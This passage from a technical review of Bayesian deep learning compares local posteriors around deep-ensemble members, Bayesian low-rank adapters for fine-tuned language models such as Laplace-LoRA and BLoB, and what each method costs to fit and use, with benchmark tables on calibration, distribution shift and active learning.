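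Eschenhagen and colleagues found the opposite on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Averaged over all corruptions, one network with Laplace had a better log-likelihood and a lower calibration error than a plain ensemble of ten, though the ensemble was very slightly more accurate. Their tuning of Laplace probably explains much of this. They chose the smallest prior precision that kept mean confidence on validation images above 94%, just below the MAP network's accuracy. This lowers the network's confidence about as far as possible without making it clearly underconfident on clean images, and lower confidence helps on corrupted ones. The plain ensemble was not tuned this way, and its mean confidence on clean images was 96.1%. The result therefore favours a tuned predictor over an untuned one, and does not settle whether the posterior itself can replace extra networks.

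### Why the benefit disappears

Jordahn and colleagues ruled out too few samples as the cause, because the scores had levelled off by 200 samples. They also ruled out an uneven division of samples among the members, because the main experiment already divided them evenly, which helped slightly in nearly every case.

The equal mixture weights don't seem to be at fault either. When Jordahn and colleagues learned the weights from validation data for the CIFAR models, they came out almost perfectly uniform, with a normalised entropy of at least 0.99997. For 20 members, that means weights within about 1% of each other. Eschenhagen and colleagues had reached a similar result using estimated marginal likelihoods, which barely differed between members.

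Jordahn and colleagues varied the width of the local posteriors by multiplying all the covariances by a number between 0.001 and 1, using the smaller networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Narrower posteriors gave better predictions in every case except SWAG with five members on CIFAR-10. For SWAG on CIFAR-10, some intermediate widths beat both the full-width mixture and the plain ensemble, most clearly with five or ten members. Local spread can therefore help a medium-sized ensemble, but the comparison used test data, so a user choosing the width on validation data might gain less.

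A likely reason is that Jordahn and colleagues tuned each posterior for a network used alone. A single network has no disagreement term, so its local variance has to supply all the missing uncertainty. Suppose tuning sets $v_m$ equal to $\tau^2$. One network then has the correct total variance of $\tau^2$, but an ensemble of 20 has $1.95\,\tau^2$, almost twice the correct value.

The calibration results support this explanation. The confidence of an average can't exceed the average confidence of its members:

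$$\max_c\frac1M\sum_m p_m(c)\;\le\;\frac1M\sum_m\max_c p_m(c)$$

On CIFAR-100, a mixture of 20 SWAG posteriors was more accurate than a single one (79.4% against 74.4%), but its calibration error was 7.9%, compared with 2.0% for the single posterior and 4.9% for a plain ensemble. The single posterior's mean confidence was at most 76.4%, given its accuracy and calibration error. Averaging can hardly raise that confidence, so the mixture must have been underconfident by about three percentage points or more. MAP networks start out overconfident, which leaves room for averaging to lower their confidence. Seligmann and colleagues saw the same underconfidence on iWildCam.

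Tuning the members together should then help. Eschenhagen and colleagues did this by choosing one prior precision for the whole mixture, and its mean confidence on clean CIFAR-10 images stayed at 93.8%. Joint tuning may be one reason their results were more favourable, although they also used fewer networks and focused on shifted data.

Jordahn and colleagues also suggest that the approximations may be too crude, because they assume a Gaussian shape or ignore every layer but the last. Flows can correct a Gaussian's shape, but their results were mixed. On CIFAR-100 they made the 20-member mixture worse, and using a longer sequence of 30 flows lowered its score further, to −0.820. On QM9, 30 flows raised the score from 3.355 to 3.406. SWAG covers all the weights and also fell behind on the image tasks, so ignoring the earlier layers isn't the whole problem. They also suggest that the prior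 may be poorly chosen, but none of the experiments tested this directly.

Theory also does not guarantee that a local posterior will improve an ensemble. Averaging the predictions of several networks guarantees only that the loss is no higher than the networks' mean loss, and samples from a local posterior usually fit worse than the network at its centre. Their average can therefore beat a typical sample and still do worse than the central network.

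Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues prove that deep ensembles perform exact Bayesian model averaging under a learned prior. Their proof does not require the posterior to consist of isolated points, so a local posterior spread along a perfectly flat valley of best-fitting weights would also be optimal. Under the theorem, spread is suboptimal only if it worsens the fit, as the spread of Gaussian samples usually does. The theorem does not cover predictions on new data.

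### Unfamiliar data

Local posteriors improved the detection of unfamiliar inputs even in large ensembles. Jordahn and colleagues tested the image models on house numbers and on the other CIFAR dataset, the text models on financial news, and the molecular models on a different collection of molecules. With few ensemble members, adding local posteriors improved both AUROC and the log predictive density on familiar data. With 10 or 20 members, AUROC was still very slightly higher, but the log density was often lower. The best local method varied between tasks, and on QM9 the averaged weights without sampling again beat SWAG.

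### Samplers do better than Gaussians

Monte Carlo sampling around each member has given more consistent gains. The 2025 sampler by Sommer and colleagues improved on the plain ensemble's log predictive density in seven of eight classification experiments and tied in the other. The gains ranged from 0.005 on a dataset of personal incomes to 0.142 on Ionosphere. A single chain beat the whole plain ensemble in four of the eight experiments, so a good local posterior can sometimes replace several networks.

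These networks were small, with at most 106,190 weights. In Sommer and colleagues' larger CIFAR-10 test in 2026, sampling raised the ensemble's accuracy as well as its log density. The extra gradient steps may therefore have found better networks, much as SWAG's averaged weights often beat the original ones. The starting ensemble was also weak, with an accuracy of about 90%, while a single plain network in Jordahn and colleagues' experiments reached 93.8% on the same dataset. Nobody in these studies compared the samplers with SWAG or Laplace in ensembles of 20 well-trained networks, where the Gaussian posteriors stopped helping.

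## Do cheap posteriors help fine-tuned language models?

Most of the networks discussed so far were small, and many were trained from scratch. Language models have billions of weights, and most users only fine-tune a pretrained one. Fine-tuning on a small dataset often makes a model badly overconfident, so adding a posterior afterwards is appealing. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest test, which found that adjusting a single temperature often calibrates a fine-tuned model as well as Bayesian methods do.

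### A posterior over the adapter

All the methods here build on LoRA, which freezes each pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ and learns a small correction to it. For a layer with input $a$, the output becomes

$$h=W_0a+BAa$$

where $B$ has only $r$ columns and $A$ only $r$ rows. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, $W_0$ has 16.8 million entries. With $r=8$, $A$ and $B$ together have 65,536. The pair is called an adapter.

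Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, placed the posterior on the adapters alone. For Llama-2-7B, the adapters have about 6 million weights, compared with 7 billion in the full model. They also argue that a posterior should help most in fine-tuning, because fine-tuning datasets are often small, whereas pretraining uses so much data that the resulting models are reasonably well calibrated.

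However, the posterior does not include uncertainty about the frozen weights. Suppose a model learned a wrong fact about glaciers during pretraining, and the fine-tuning questions never cover it. Every sampled adapter uses the same frozen weights, so the samples will probably all repeat the error, and their agreement is only weak evidence that the answer is right. Even exact inference over the adapter matrices $A$ and $B$ would not give the Bayesian model average over the whole network.

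### Laplace-LoRA

Yang and colleagues' method, Laplace-LoRA, applies the linearised Laplace approximation to an adapter that ordinary fine-tuning has already produced.

1. Treat $A$ and $B$ as two separate linear layers and compute Kronecker-factored curvature for each. One factor is 8 by 8, but the other is 4,096 by 4,096, as large as the frozen matrix. The method therefore builds a low-rank version of the large factor directly, without ever storing the full one.
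2. Choose the prior precision by maximising the estimated marginal likelihood on the training data.
3. For a new question, draw logits for the possible answers from the linearised model's Gaussian and average the resulting probabilities.

Yang and colleagues found that sampling logits worked much better than the probit formula or the Laplace bridge, possibly because those approximations ignore correlations between the logits. The method suits multiple-choice questions because they require only the logits of a few answer letters. Free text would require a distribution over the whole vocabulary at every step.

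### Training-Free Bayesianization

A simpler idea is to add as much noise to the adapter as it can tolerate. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models*, do this without computing any gradients or curvature. They start with the singular value decomposition $B=U\,\mathrm{diag}(d)\,V^\top$ and rewrite the adapter as

$$B'=U\,\mathrm{diag}(d),\qquad A'=V^\top A$$

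The product $B'A'$ is unchanged. They then add independent Gaussian noise to $A'$, with standard deviation $\sigma/d_i$ in row $i$. Multiplying by $B'$ scales row $i$ by $d_i$, so the noise in the full weight matrix has standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of the $r$ output directions the adapter can reach and is zero in all the others.

A binary search finds the largest noise scale $\sigma$ that changes the negative log-likelihood on an "anchor" dataset by no more than 0.3%. The anchor can be the training set or unlabelled data that the model has labelled itself. All layers share one $\sigma$, and each prediction averages over ten noisy adapters.

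Shi and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this search is equivalent to a generalised form of variational inference, in which the tolerance determines how strongly the prior counts. That is a looser target than the posterior. Small noise raises the average loss $L$ by about $\sigma^2h/2$, where $h$ is the total curvature of the average loss in the noisy directions, so the search stops near

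$$\sigma^2\approx\frac{0.006\,L}{h}$$

With ten times as many similar examples, both averages, and therefore $\sigma$, would stay about the same, but the variance of a true posterior would shrink roughly tenfold in directions that the data determine. Dropout with a fixed rate has much the same weakness.

### Learning the spread during fine-tuning

*BLoB* (2024) learns the posterior while training the adapter. Each entry of $A$ has its own mean and standard deviation, while $B$ is an ordinary matrix. Each training step samples one $A$, computes the loss, and updates the means, the standard deviations and $B$ by gradient descent, with a penalty for moving far from the prior. Training can therefore look for weights that still work when noise is added, whereas a post-hoc method starts from an adapter that is already trained.

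ScalaBL (Samplawski et al., 2025) puts a random vector $s$ of length $r$ between the two matrices, making the correction $B\,\mathrm{diag}(s)\,A$. It learns 8 variances for the layer described above, compared with 32,768 for BLoB.

*Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) generates both $A$ and $B$ from small random matrices, which are 9 by 9 in the main experiments. A normalising flow gives these matrices a flexible distribution, and learned projections expand them to full size. If all the randomness shrinks to zero, the method becomes ordinary LoRA.

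A deep ensemble in this setting is a set of adapters trained with different random seeds on one frozen model. Cordero-Encinar, Tyukin and Duncan (2026), in *Soft Specialists*, object that nothing coordinates such members as samples from a posterior. They train the adapters jointly, using the loss

$$\ell_\alpha=-\frac1\alpha\log\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^M p_m(y\mid x)^\alpha$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 0, this becomes the average loss of the individual members, and at $\alpha=1$ it is the loss of their averaged prediction. If two adapters give the right answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the loss is 1.20 as $\alpha$ approaches 0 and 0.69 at $\alpha=1$. At $\alpha=1$, the better adapter gets 90% of the training signal from that example, so the members specialise. Their disagreement can then reflect contradictory training data as well as missing data, so it doesn't measure the same thing as disagreement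 under the ordinary posterior.

### Results on Llama 2

Lin and colleagues compared several of these methods on Llama-2-7B, using the same six datasets that Yang and colleagues had used to test Laplace-LoRA. Winogrande contains sentences with a blank and two options for filling it, ARC and OpenBookQA contain school science questions, and BoolQ contains yes/no questions about a passage. The table gives negative log-likelihoods.

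| Dataset | Plain adapter | Temperature scaling | Laplace-LoRA | BLoB | Bayesian-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande, small | 2.75 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Winogrande, medium | 2.43 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1.64 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| BoolQ | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.29 |

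Laplace-LoRA beat temperature scaling on all six datasets, but by 0.05 at most. On five of them, temperature scaling alone gave more than four-fifths of Laplace-LoRA's improvement over the plain adapter. Laplace-LoRA also had lower calibration error on every dataset except ARC-Challenge, where its error was 7.5% and temperature scaling's was 4.6%.

Small gaps in this table are not very reliable. Temperature scaling cannot change which answer a model ranks highest, but the reported accuracy on the small Winogrande set is 68.0% for the plain adapter and 67.0% after scaling, so the two rows must come from different training runs.

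Bayesian-LoRA's result on that dataset is odd because it had the lowest calibration error, 4.9%, but a negative log-likelihood of 0.79, which is worse than the 0.69 from answering 50:50 every time. A small share of extremely confident errors could produce both numbers. Lin and colleagues also trained with label smoothing, which discourages extreme confidence by setting the target for the right answer slightly below 100%. The plain adapter was wrong on 32% of questions, so its negative log-likelihood of 2.75 implies that it was typically more than 99.9% confident in its wrong answers. Label smoothing would normally prevent this, so the plain adapter was probably trained without it, and smoothing rather than the posterior may explain some of Bayesian-LoRA's better calibration.

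### Datasets on which fine-tuning changes little

Samplawski and colleagues argue that these datasets are a poor test because a newer model already answers most of the questions correctly before fine-tuning. On ARC-Challenge, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 0.912 to 0.918, though another of their tables gives 0.912 for the fine-tuned model, which would make the gain zero. Results were similar on ARC-Easy, OpenBookQA and BoolQ. If fine-tuning barely improves accuracy, a Bayesian version of it mainly uses a lot of compute to calibrate the model on familiar data.

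They therefore added tasks with more to learn. In SymbolicRegressionQA, the model picks the formula for a plotted curve from four options, and fine-tuning raised accuracy from 67.3% to 96.6%. On SLAKE, a set of yes/no questions about medical images, accuracy rose from 78.9% to 89.2%. MathVerse, which has math questions with diagrams, stayed difficult, with accuracy rising only from 50.2% to 51.3%.

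The largest gain was on Circuit Logic, where the model works out whether a drawn circuit outputs true or false. Accuracy rose from 38.7% to 84.2%, but this overstates what the model learned. Several fine-tuned models in a later test scored exactly 61.3% on the same circuits, which is 100% minus the pretrained model's 38.7%. The pretrained model was probably giving every circuit the same answer, the less common of the two. Always giving the other answer would have scored 61.3%.

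### Calibration in the larger benchmark

Samplawski and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They also fine-tuned Qwen3-VL models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, which accept images as well as text. Every method used LoRA with $r=8$. The sampling methods averaged ten samples per prediction, and the ensembles had ten adapters. The scores are means over four random seeds. The table shows negative log-likelihoods for the models with 8 billion parameters.

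| Method | ARC-Challenge | Winogrande, small | Winogrande, large | SLAKE | MathVerse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adapter | 0.833 | 2.614 | 0.362 | 0.980 | 4.757 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.277 | 0.583 | 0.369 | 0.270 | 1.136 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 0.853 | 0.605 | 0.338 | 0.320 | 1.107 |
| Training-Free Bayesianization | 0.578 | 1.867 | 0.361 | 0.582 | 3.180 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.640 | 1.803 | 0.358 | 0.716 | 1.849 |
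| BLoB | 0.258 | 0.613 | 0.356 | 0.276 | 1.218 |
| ScalaBL | 0.264 | 0.648 | 0.390 | 0.265 | 1.072 |

The benchmark has thirteen such test sets at this model size, counting two versions of the circuit task. Temperature scaling had a better likelihood than Laplace-LoRA on ten of them, and a better likelihood than Training-Free Bayesianization and the ensemble on twelve each. It was about even with the learned posteriors, beating BLoB on eight sets and ScalaBL on seven. Many of the gaps are small, but the post-hoc methods clearly have no general advantage over a single temperature.

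Training-Free Bayesianization usually adds too little noise. On the small Winogrande set, it reduced calibration error only from 22.7% to 19.9%, while temperature scaling reduced it to 12.6%. Shi and colleagues had noted that one can use a larger tolerance for an overfitted adapter, but the benchmark kept the default of 0.3%.

Laplace-LoRA often failed in the opposite direction. The next table gives calibration errors on ARC-Challenge as the model grows.

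| Parameters | Accuracy, plain adapter | Plain adapter | Temperature scaling | Laplace-LoRA | Training-Free Bayesianization | BLoB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 60.1% | 36.3% | 8.4% | 5.7% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| 1.7 billion | 78.0% | 20.0% | 6.4% | 18.3% | 14.5% | 7.2% |
| 4 billion | 88.7% | 10.0% | 2.6% | 31.9% | 7.1% | 3.1% |
| 8 billion | 91.2% | 7.9% | 2.8% | 42.9% | 6.5% | 3.0% |
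| 14 billion | 93.5% | 5.7% | 1.9% | 45.7% | 4.5% | 3.4% |

The Laplace version of the 14-billion-parameter model answered 90.1% of the questions correctly, so overconfidence could account for at most about 10 points of its 45.7% calibration error. Almost all of the error must be underconfidence, which puts its mean confidence somewhere near 45%. The smallest model's mean confidence was between 53% and 64%, which happened to be close to its accuracy of 58%. The posterior was evidently far too wide for the larger models, most likely because the prior precision was poorly chosen. This is avoidable, since Laplace-LoRA had a calibration error of only 3.4% on ARC-Easy with Llama-2-7B, at an accuracy of 85%.

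### Small training sets, trained for a long time

Winogrande comes in nested training sets of 160, 640, 2,558 and 10,234 examples. Samplawski and colleagues found that the Bayesian methods helped most on the small sets and that the differences between all methods shrank as the data grew. The plain adapter's negative log-likelihood fell from 3.03 with the smallest set to 0.36 with the largest, where every method scored between 0.34 and 0.39.

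The number of passes through the data changed along with the size of the training set. Every run lasted 5,000 steps with four examples per step, or 125 passes through the smallest set but only two through the largest. The plain adapter therefore had far more opportunity to overfit on the small sets, and stopping earlier might have removed part of the problem that the posteriors were correcting.

On the small training sets, every method scored worse than a constant confidence equal to the plain adapter's accuracy. After training on 640 examples, the plain adapter got 76.0% of the answers right. Giving each of its answers a confidence of 76% would produce a log loss of 0.551, lower than that of any method in the benchmark. The same is true with 160 examples. With 2,558, BLoB, ScalaBL and Laplace-LoRA all beat the constant confidence, so their probabilities carried useful information about which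 answers to trust.

Temperature scaling also used a labelled validation set, which a user with 640 examples might lack. For Winogrande, this set contains 30,164 examples, and a user who had that many would want to train on them. Fitting a single temperature requires far fewer examples, but it still requires some validation data, whereas Laplace-LoRA and Training-Free Bayesianization can be tuned on the training data.

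### Distribution shift

A temperature chosen on familiar questions may not suit unfamiliar ones, so posteriors should have their best chance of helping under distribution shift. The benchmark tested this in two ways with the 8-billion-parameter model. In the first, models trained on OpenBookQA were tested on five harder subjects from the exam collection MMLU. The second used the circuit task, in which every circuit can also be written as a formula. Models trained on one form were tested on the other. The table gives negative log-likelihoods, averaged over the five subjects for MMLU.

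| Method | MMLU | From circuits to formulas | From formulas to circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adapter | 1.24 | 0.430 | 0.624 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.77 | 0.412 | 0.625 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 0.81 | 0.470 | 0.637 |
| Training-Free Bayesianization | 0.99 | 0.538 | 0.668 |
| Ensemble of ten | 1.08 | 0.395 | 0.585 |
| BLoB | 0.89 | 0.395 | 0.583 |
| ScalaBL | 0.80 | 0.463 | 0.625 |

On MMLU, temperature scaling was best on every subject except biology, even though its temperature came from OpenBookQA. But in the older results on Llama-2-7B, Laplace-LoRA had a slightly better likelihood than temperature scaling on five of six shifted datasets. On the sixth, which contained legal questions, both did worse than giving all four options equal probability.

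The results differ on the circuit task. In the formulas-to-circuits direction, the plain adapter got 64.5% right, barely more than the 61.3% from always giving the more common answer, while BLoB got 74.0%. Changing the temperature cannot produce such a gain, and neither post-hoc method did. Training-Free Bayesianization lost more than five points of accuracy in both directions.

Temperature scaling hurt the 4-billion-parameter model. The adapter trained on formulas was already well calibrated on them, and the fitted temperature made it slightly more confident. On circuits, where the adapter was often wrong, the extra confidence raised the negative log-likelihood from 0.773 to 0.848. Laplace-LoRA lowered it to 0.703 and Training-Free Bayesianization to 0.650. Both gains are modest, since a 50:50 guess scores 0.693, but the results show that a fitted temperature can fail when new data require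 the opposite correction.

Samplawski and colleagues also added increasing noise to the SLAKE images, and accuracy fell for every method. At the highest noise level, the plain adapter stayed confident on the images it got wrong, while Laplace-LoRA, Training-Free Bayesianization, BLoB and ScalaBL were much less confident. Temperature scaling was again competitive.

### Choosing which examples to label

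Sampled adapters can disagree with one another, and temperature scaling cannot reproduce that disagreement. It matters in active learning, where a model repeatedly selects the examples that people should label next. On the curve-and-formula task, each run began with ten labelled examples. In every round, the researchers trained a new adapter for 1,000 steps, scored 1,000 random candidates and added labels for the ten with the highest scores. The sampling methods scored candidates by the mutual information between label and weights. The plain and temperature-scaled adapters used the entropy of their predictions, which is also high for questions that are merely ambiguous.

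All the Bayesian methods except Laplace-LoRA had a better likelihood than the single adapters. ScalaBL did especially well, followed by the ensemble and Training-Free Bayesianization, while BLoB was only about as good as Monte Carlo dropout. This ranking differs from the one for calibration. Samplawski and colleagues suspect that Laplace-LoRA did poorly because the training sets were too small to estimate the curvature well.

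This is the benchmark's best evidence that a post-hoc posterior can be useful. However, each method both selected the examples and made the final predictions, so part of the advantage may come from predicting better with few examples rather than from choosing better ones. Training the same kind of adapter on each method's selections would separate these two effects.

Some of the other gains are also hard to attribute to the posterior. On MathVerse, ScalaBL answered 58.4% of the questions correctly, the ensemble 57.1% and BLoB 56.9%, compared with 51.3% for the plain adapter. Laplace-LoRA and Training-Free Bayesianization did not improve on the plain adapter, scoring 51.2% and 50.3%. Every method that improved accuracy either changed how the adapter was trained or trained more than one. For BLoB and ScalaBL, noise during training may simply have produced a better average adapter.

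### Free-form text

Multiple-choice questions don't cover most uses of language models. In free text, a Bayesian average also has to account for how well each adapter fits the answer so far. Suppose one adapter always writes "left" twice and another always writes "right" twice. Averaging over whole answers with equal weights gives "left left" and "right right" a probability of one half each. Averaging the adapters' predictions with equal weights at every word gives "left right" a probability of one quarter, although neither adapter would ever write it. The correct procedure gives more weight, after each word, to the adapters that predicted it, which is impossible with a single adapter and a temperature.

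Lin and colleagues provide some evidence beyond multiple-choice questions by measuring how well fine-tuned models predict the next token in WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The negative log-likelihood was 1.75 for the plain adapter, 1.77 with temperature scaling, 1.70 with dropout and 1.66 with Bayesian-LoRA. Calibration errors were all between 1.4% and 1.6%, so there was little overconfidence to correct.

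The differences were much larger on MATH, a set of competition problems for which the models write out their reasoning. The table shows the negative log-likelihood of the reasoning and the accuracy of the final answers for two Qwen models, with 14 and 30 billion parameters.

| Method | Loss, 14 billion | Accuracy, 14 billion | Loss, 30 billion | Accuracy, 30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 2.165 | 49.8% | 1.096 | 61.8% |
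| Temperature scaling | 1.96 | 49.9% | 1.021 | 61.7% |
| Laplace-LoRA | 0.81 | 49.8% | 0.904 | 61.8% |
| BLoB | 1.21 | 47.2% | 0.993 | 60.4% |
| Bayesian-LoRA | 0.513 | 51.1% | 0.721 | 61.9% |

Here Laplace-LoRA clearly beat temperature scaling, especially on the smaller model. If the result holds up, different tokens need very different corrections, which an input-dependent posterior can provide. However, the plain baseline looks weak because its loss of 2.165 is higher than the 1.75 on Wikipedia text, and worked solutions are usually easier to predict than encyclopedia prose. The 14-billion-parameter model may therefore have been badly overfitted.

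The large improvements in loss also left the answers almost unchanged. A low token probability can reflect uncertainty about whether a step is correct, or only about how to word it. The posterior would help in deciding when to trust a solution only if it gave wrong final answers lower confidence than right ones, and better token probabilities don't guarantee that.

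## What does each method cost to fit and to use?

Methods with similar scores can need very different amounts of computation and storage. The network is trained once and the posterior is fitted once, but the model needs storage for as long as it is in use and computation for every prediction. A posterior that takes minutes to fit can therefore use more resources overall than an ensemble that took days to train.

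### Four costs for six methods

In the table, $d$ is the number of weights in the network, $F$ the number of features entering the last layer and $C$ the number of classes. $K$ is the number of columns in SWAG's low-rank matrix, $M$ the number of ensemble members and $S$ the number of weight samples. A pass means running one input forward through one network. Both Laplace rows assume Kronecker factors.

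| Method | Training | Fitting the posterior | Numbers stored | Computation per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP network | One run | None | $d$ | 1 pass |
| Last-layer Laplace | One run | One sweep through the data | $d+F^2+C^2$ | 1 pass and a small matrix calculation |
| Full-network linearised Laplace | One run | One sweep, with derivatives for every layer | About $3d$ if the layers are square | 1 pass and the derivatives of all $C$ outputs |
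| SWAG | One run | Some extra epochs | $(K+2)d$ | $S$ passes |
| Deep ensemble | $M$ runs | None | $Md$ | $M$ passes |
| Monte Carlo sampler | One run per chain | Warm-up and sampling steps | $Sd$ | $S$ passes |

SWAG needs far less training than a deep ensemble. But with 30 samples it takes 30 forward passes per prediction, six times as many as an ensemble of five.

### Why the two Laplace versions differ so much

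In last-layer Laplace, the distribution of the logits follows directly from the features $\phi$ that the ordinary pass has already computed. If the user adds the prior to each Kronecker factor separately, the covariance of the logits is

$$\big(\phi^\top \tilde Q^{-1}\phi\big)\,\tilde W^{-1}$$

where $\tilde Q$ is the input factor and $\tilde W$ the output factor, each with the prior added. Only the number in brackets changes from one input to the next. With 2,048 features it takes about 4.2 million multiplications, whereas a 50-layer residual network with that many features needs about 4 billion for a single pass.

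The full-network version needs the Jacobian $J(x)$, which has one row per output. Standard software computes each row with a backward pass, which takes about twice as long as a forward pass. Each input therefore takes as long as about 21 forward passes with ten classes, and about 2,000 with 1,000 classes. Daxberger and colleagues say linearisation fell out of favour in deep learning because of this per-input computation.

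When there are many classes, sampling from the linearised model takes less compute. Each sample requires only the product $J(x)(w-\hat w)$, the derivative in a single direction, which takes about as long as two or three forward passes. Twenty samples would then take 40 to 60 passes instead of 2,000, but would add some sampling noise.

### Storing a posterior over 1,000 classes

Suppose the last layer has 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, and so 2,048,000 weights. The full covariance matrix has the square of that number of entries, about 4.2 trillion. At four bytes each, they take up 16.8 terabytes. The two Kronecker factors have

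$$2{,}048^2+1{,}000^2\approx 5.2\text{ million}$$

entries, or about 21 megabytes.

A 50-layer residual network of this shape has about 25.6 million weights and takes up 102 megabytes, so the factors add about a fifth to that. A five-member ensemble needs 512 megabytes, SWAG with $K=20$ needs 2.3 gigabytes, and 1,000 posterior samples need 102 gigabytes.

Kronecker factors become large when a network has very many outputs. For a language model with a 150,000-token vocabulary, the output factor alone would have 22.5 billion entries and take 90 gigabytes. Laplace-LoRA avoids this by using only the logits for a few answer letters.

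### Measured costs on an image classifier

In the best-known cost comparison, Daxberger and colleagues (2021) timed each method relative to a MAP network and recorded its memory use for a wide residual network on CIFAR-10. Their text gives the times only as approximate ranges.

| Method | Training time | Prediction time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP network | 1 | 1 | 11 MB |
| Last-layer Laplace | About 1 | About 1 | 12 MB |
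| Deep ensemble of 5 | 2 to 5 | 2 to 5 | 55 MB |
| Cyclical SGHMC, 12 samples | 2 to 5 | 2 to 5 | 132 MB |
| SWAG, 40 snapshots and 30 samples | Almost 2 | More than 10 | 440 MB |

The SWAG memory figure assumes the user keeps all 40 snapshots. With $K=20$, the formula above gives 242 megabytes. The sampler's 12 passes took at most five times as long as one pass, probably because some work, such as loading the images, happens only once.

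Laplace was fast partly because it used the probit formula. Sampling the logits instead made it only about 20% slower, because the network still runs only once. The covariance structure affects prediction time more. In the earlier Fashion-MNIST test, with 100 samples per prediction, prediction took 29.5 seconds with diagonal curvature, 30.6 with Kronecker factors and 62.8 with the full matrix.

These settings also allow a rough estimate of when SWAG starts to use more total compute than an ensemble. A forward pass on one image counts as one unit, and training on one image counts as three because it also needs a backward pass. Once one network is trained, training four more for an ensemble takes 60 million units, at 100 epochs of 50,000 images each. SWAG's 40 extra epochs take 6 million, and recomputing the batch-normalisation statistics for 30 fixed samples takes another 1.5 million. SWAG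 therefore saves 52.5 million units up front but uses 25 more on every prediction. The saving is gone after about 2.1 million predictions, which a popular service could make within a day but a research group may never reach.

### Measured costs on language models

The computation needed for prediction is a bigger problem for fine-tuned language models. Samplawski and colleagues also measured latency and peak memory for the text-only models in their 2026 benchmark, using batches of four Winogrande questions. The methods that average ten sampled adapters were all much slower than a single adapter, and none was significantly faster than the others. Every attention layer contains adapters, so each new sample changes the computation from the first layer onwards and the whole model has to run again.

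A typical training run took 5 to 20 minutes, so training ten adapters one after another would take a few hours at most. The adapters Yang and colleagues used for Llama-2-7B had roughly 6 million weights each, so ten of them add less than 1% to the model's size. An ensemble of ten adapters is therefore fairly easy to train and store, but each answer still takes ten times as much computation as with one adapter.

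Most methods had the same peak memory as a single adapter because the benchmark ran their samples one at a time. Laplace-LoRA needed far more, and its memory use grew steeply with model size. It was also slower than the plain adapter, even though it samples logits rather than weights. Computing derivatives probably caused both problems, since a backward pass must keep intermediate results that a forward pass alone can discard. Daxberger and colleagues measured negligible overhead for the last-layer version, but that result does not hold for a posterior over weights throughout the model.

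### Measured costs of sampling

Kobialka and colleagues trained an ensemble of ten small residual networks on CIFAR-10 in 11.6 minutes. Running a stochastic-gradient sampler from each member raised the total to 14.4 minutes, about 25% more.

That percentage depends heavily on how long the ensemble trained. Each chain took 30,000 steps. If a sampling step takes as long as a training step, the ensemble must have trained for about 120,000 steps, or roughly 600 epochs with the sampler's batch size. If it had trained for a quarter as long, the same sampling would have doubled the total.

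The sampling method takes 25% more computation to fit than the ensemble, but 100 times as much to use unless the user discards most of the samples. The settings imply 100 stored samples per chain, or 1,000 networks in all, so each prediction takes 1,000 forward passes instead of the ensemble's ten. Storage rises from 3 to about 300 megabytes.

Laplace took 12.9 minutes in the same comparison, longer than the ten-network ensemble. This result is hard to reconcile with the 2021 timings. The study ran Laplace through a separate software package, so the difference may come more from the software and training settings than from the method.

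On two small datasets, sampling took much longer than training: 12.2 times as long per ensemble member on Airfoil and 8.3 times as long on Ionosphere. These runs used the 2025 full-batch sampler by Sommer and colleagues. Each step takes two gradient evaluations over the whole training set, for a total of 120,000 evaluations per chain. This total is predictable, whereas the No-U-Turn Sampler often needs more than 90,000 gradient evaluations for warm-up alone, and the number varies between and within tasks.

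On Airfoil, running ten chains took about as long as training 125 networks. With 1,000 samples per chain, the chains need 10,000 passes per prediction, 80 times as many as the 125 networks need. This hardly matters for networks with about 1,000 weights, because 10,000 passes through such a network involve far less arithmetic than one pass through a modern image classifier. It would matter a great deal for the 22-million-weight vision transformer in the 2026 work by Sommer and colleagues, where 1,000 samples would take up 88 gigabytes. Mini-batches make it practical to run the sampler on such a network, but they don't reduce the computation or storage needed to use its samples.

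### Passing the uncertainty through in one pass

Can a user keep a posterior over many layers and still predict in one pass? Li, Klasson and colleagues (2024), in *Streamlining Prediction in Bayesian Deep Learning*, do this by giving every unit in the network a mean and a variance instead of a single value. If the weights $w_i$ and the incoming activations $a_i$ are all independent, a linear unit has mean $\sum_i \mathbb E[w_i]\,\mathbb E[a_i]$ and variance

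$$\sum_i\Big(\mathbb E[a_i]^2\,\mathrm{Var}[w_i]+\mathrm{Var}[a_i]\big(\mathbb E[w_i]^2+\mathrm{Var}[w_i]\big)\Big)$$

For example, a weight with mean 2 and variance 0.1, multiplied by an activation with mean 3 and variance 0.5, gives a product with mean 6 and variance 2.95. At each activation function, the method replaces the curve with its tangent at the mean, so a Gaussian input gives a Gaussian output.

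With independent weights and units, the computation grows in proportion to the number of weights, as in an ordinary pass. Keeping all the correlations is impractical because a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs would need on the order of $10^{12}$ operations instead of $10^6$.

The tangent approximates a ReLU poorly when the mean of the input is close to zero. If the input has a mean of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 1, the tangent is flat, so the method gives the output a mean and standard deviation of zero. The true values are 0.35 and 0.55. If the input mean is +0.1 instead, the method gives the output a standard deviation of 1, while the true value is 0.62.

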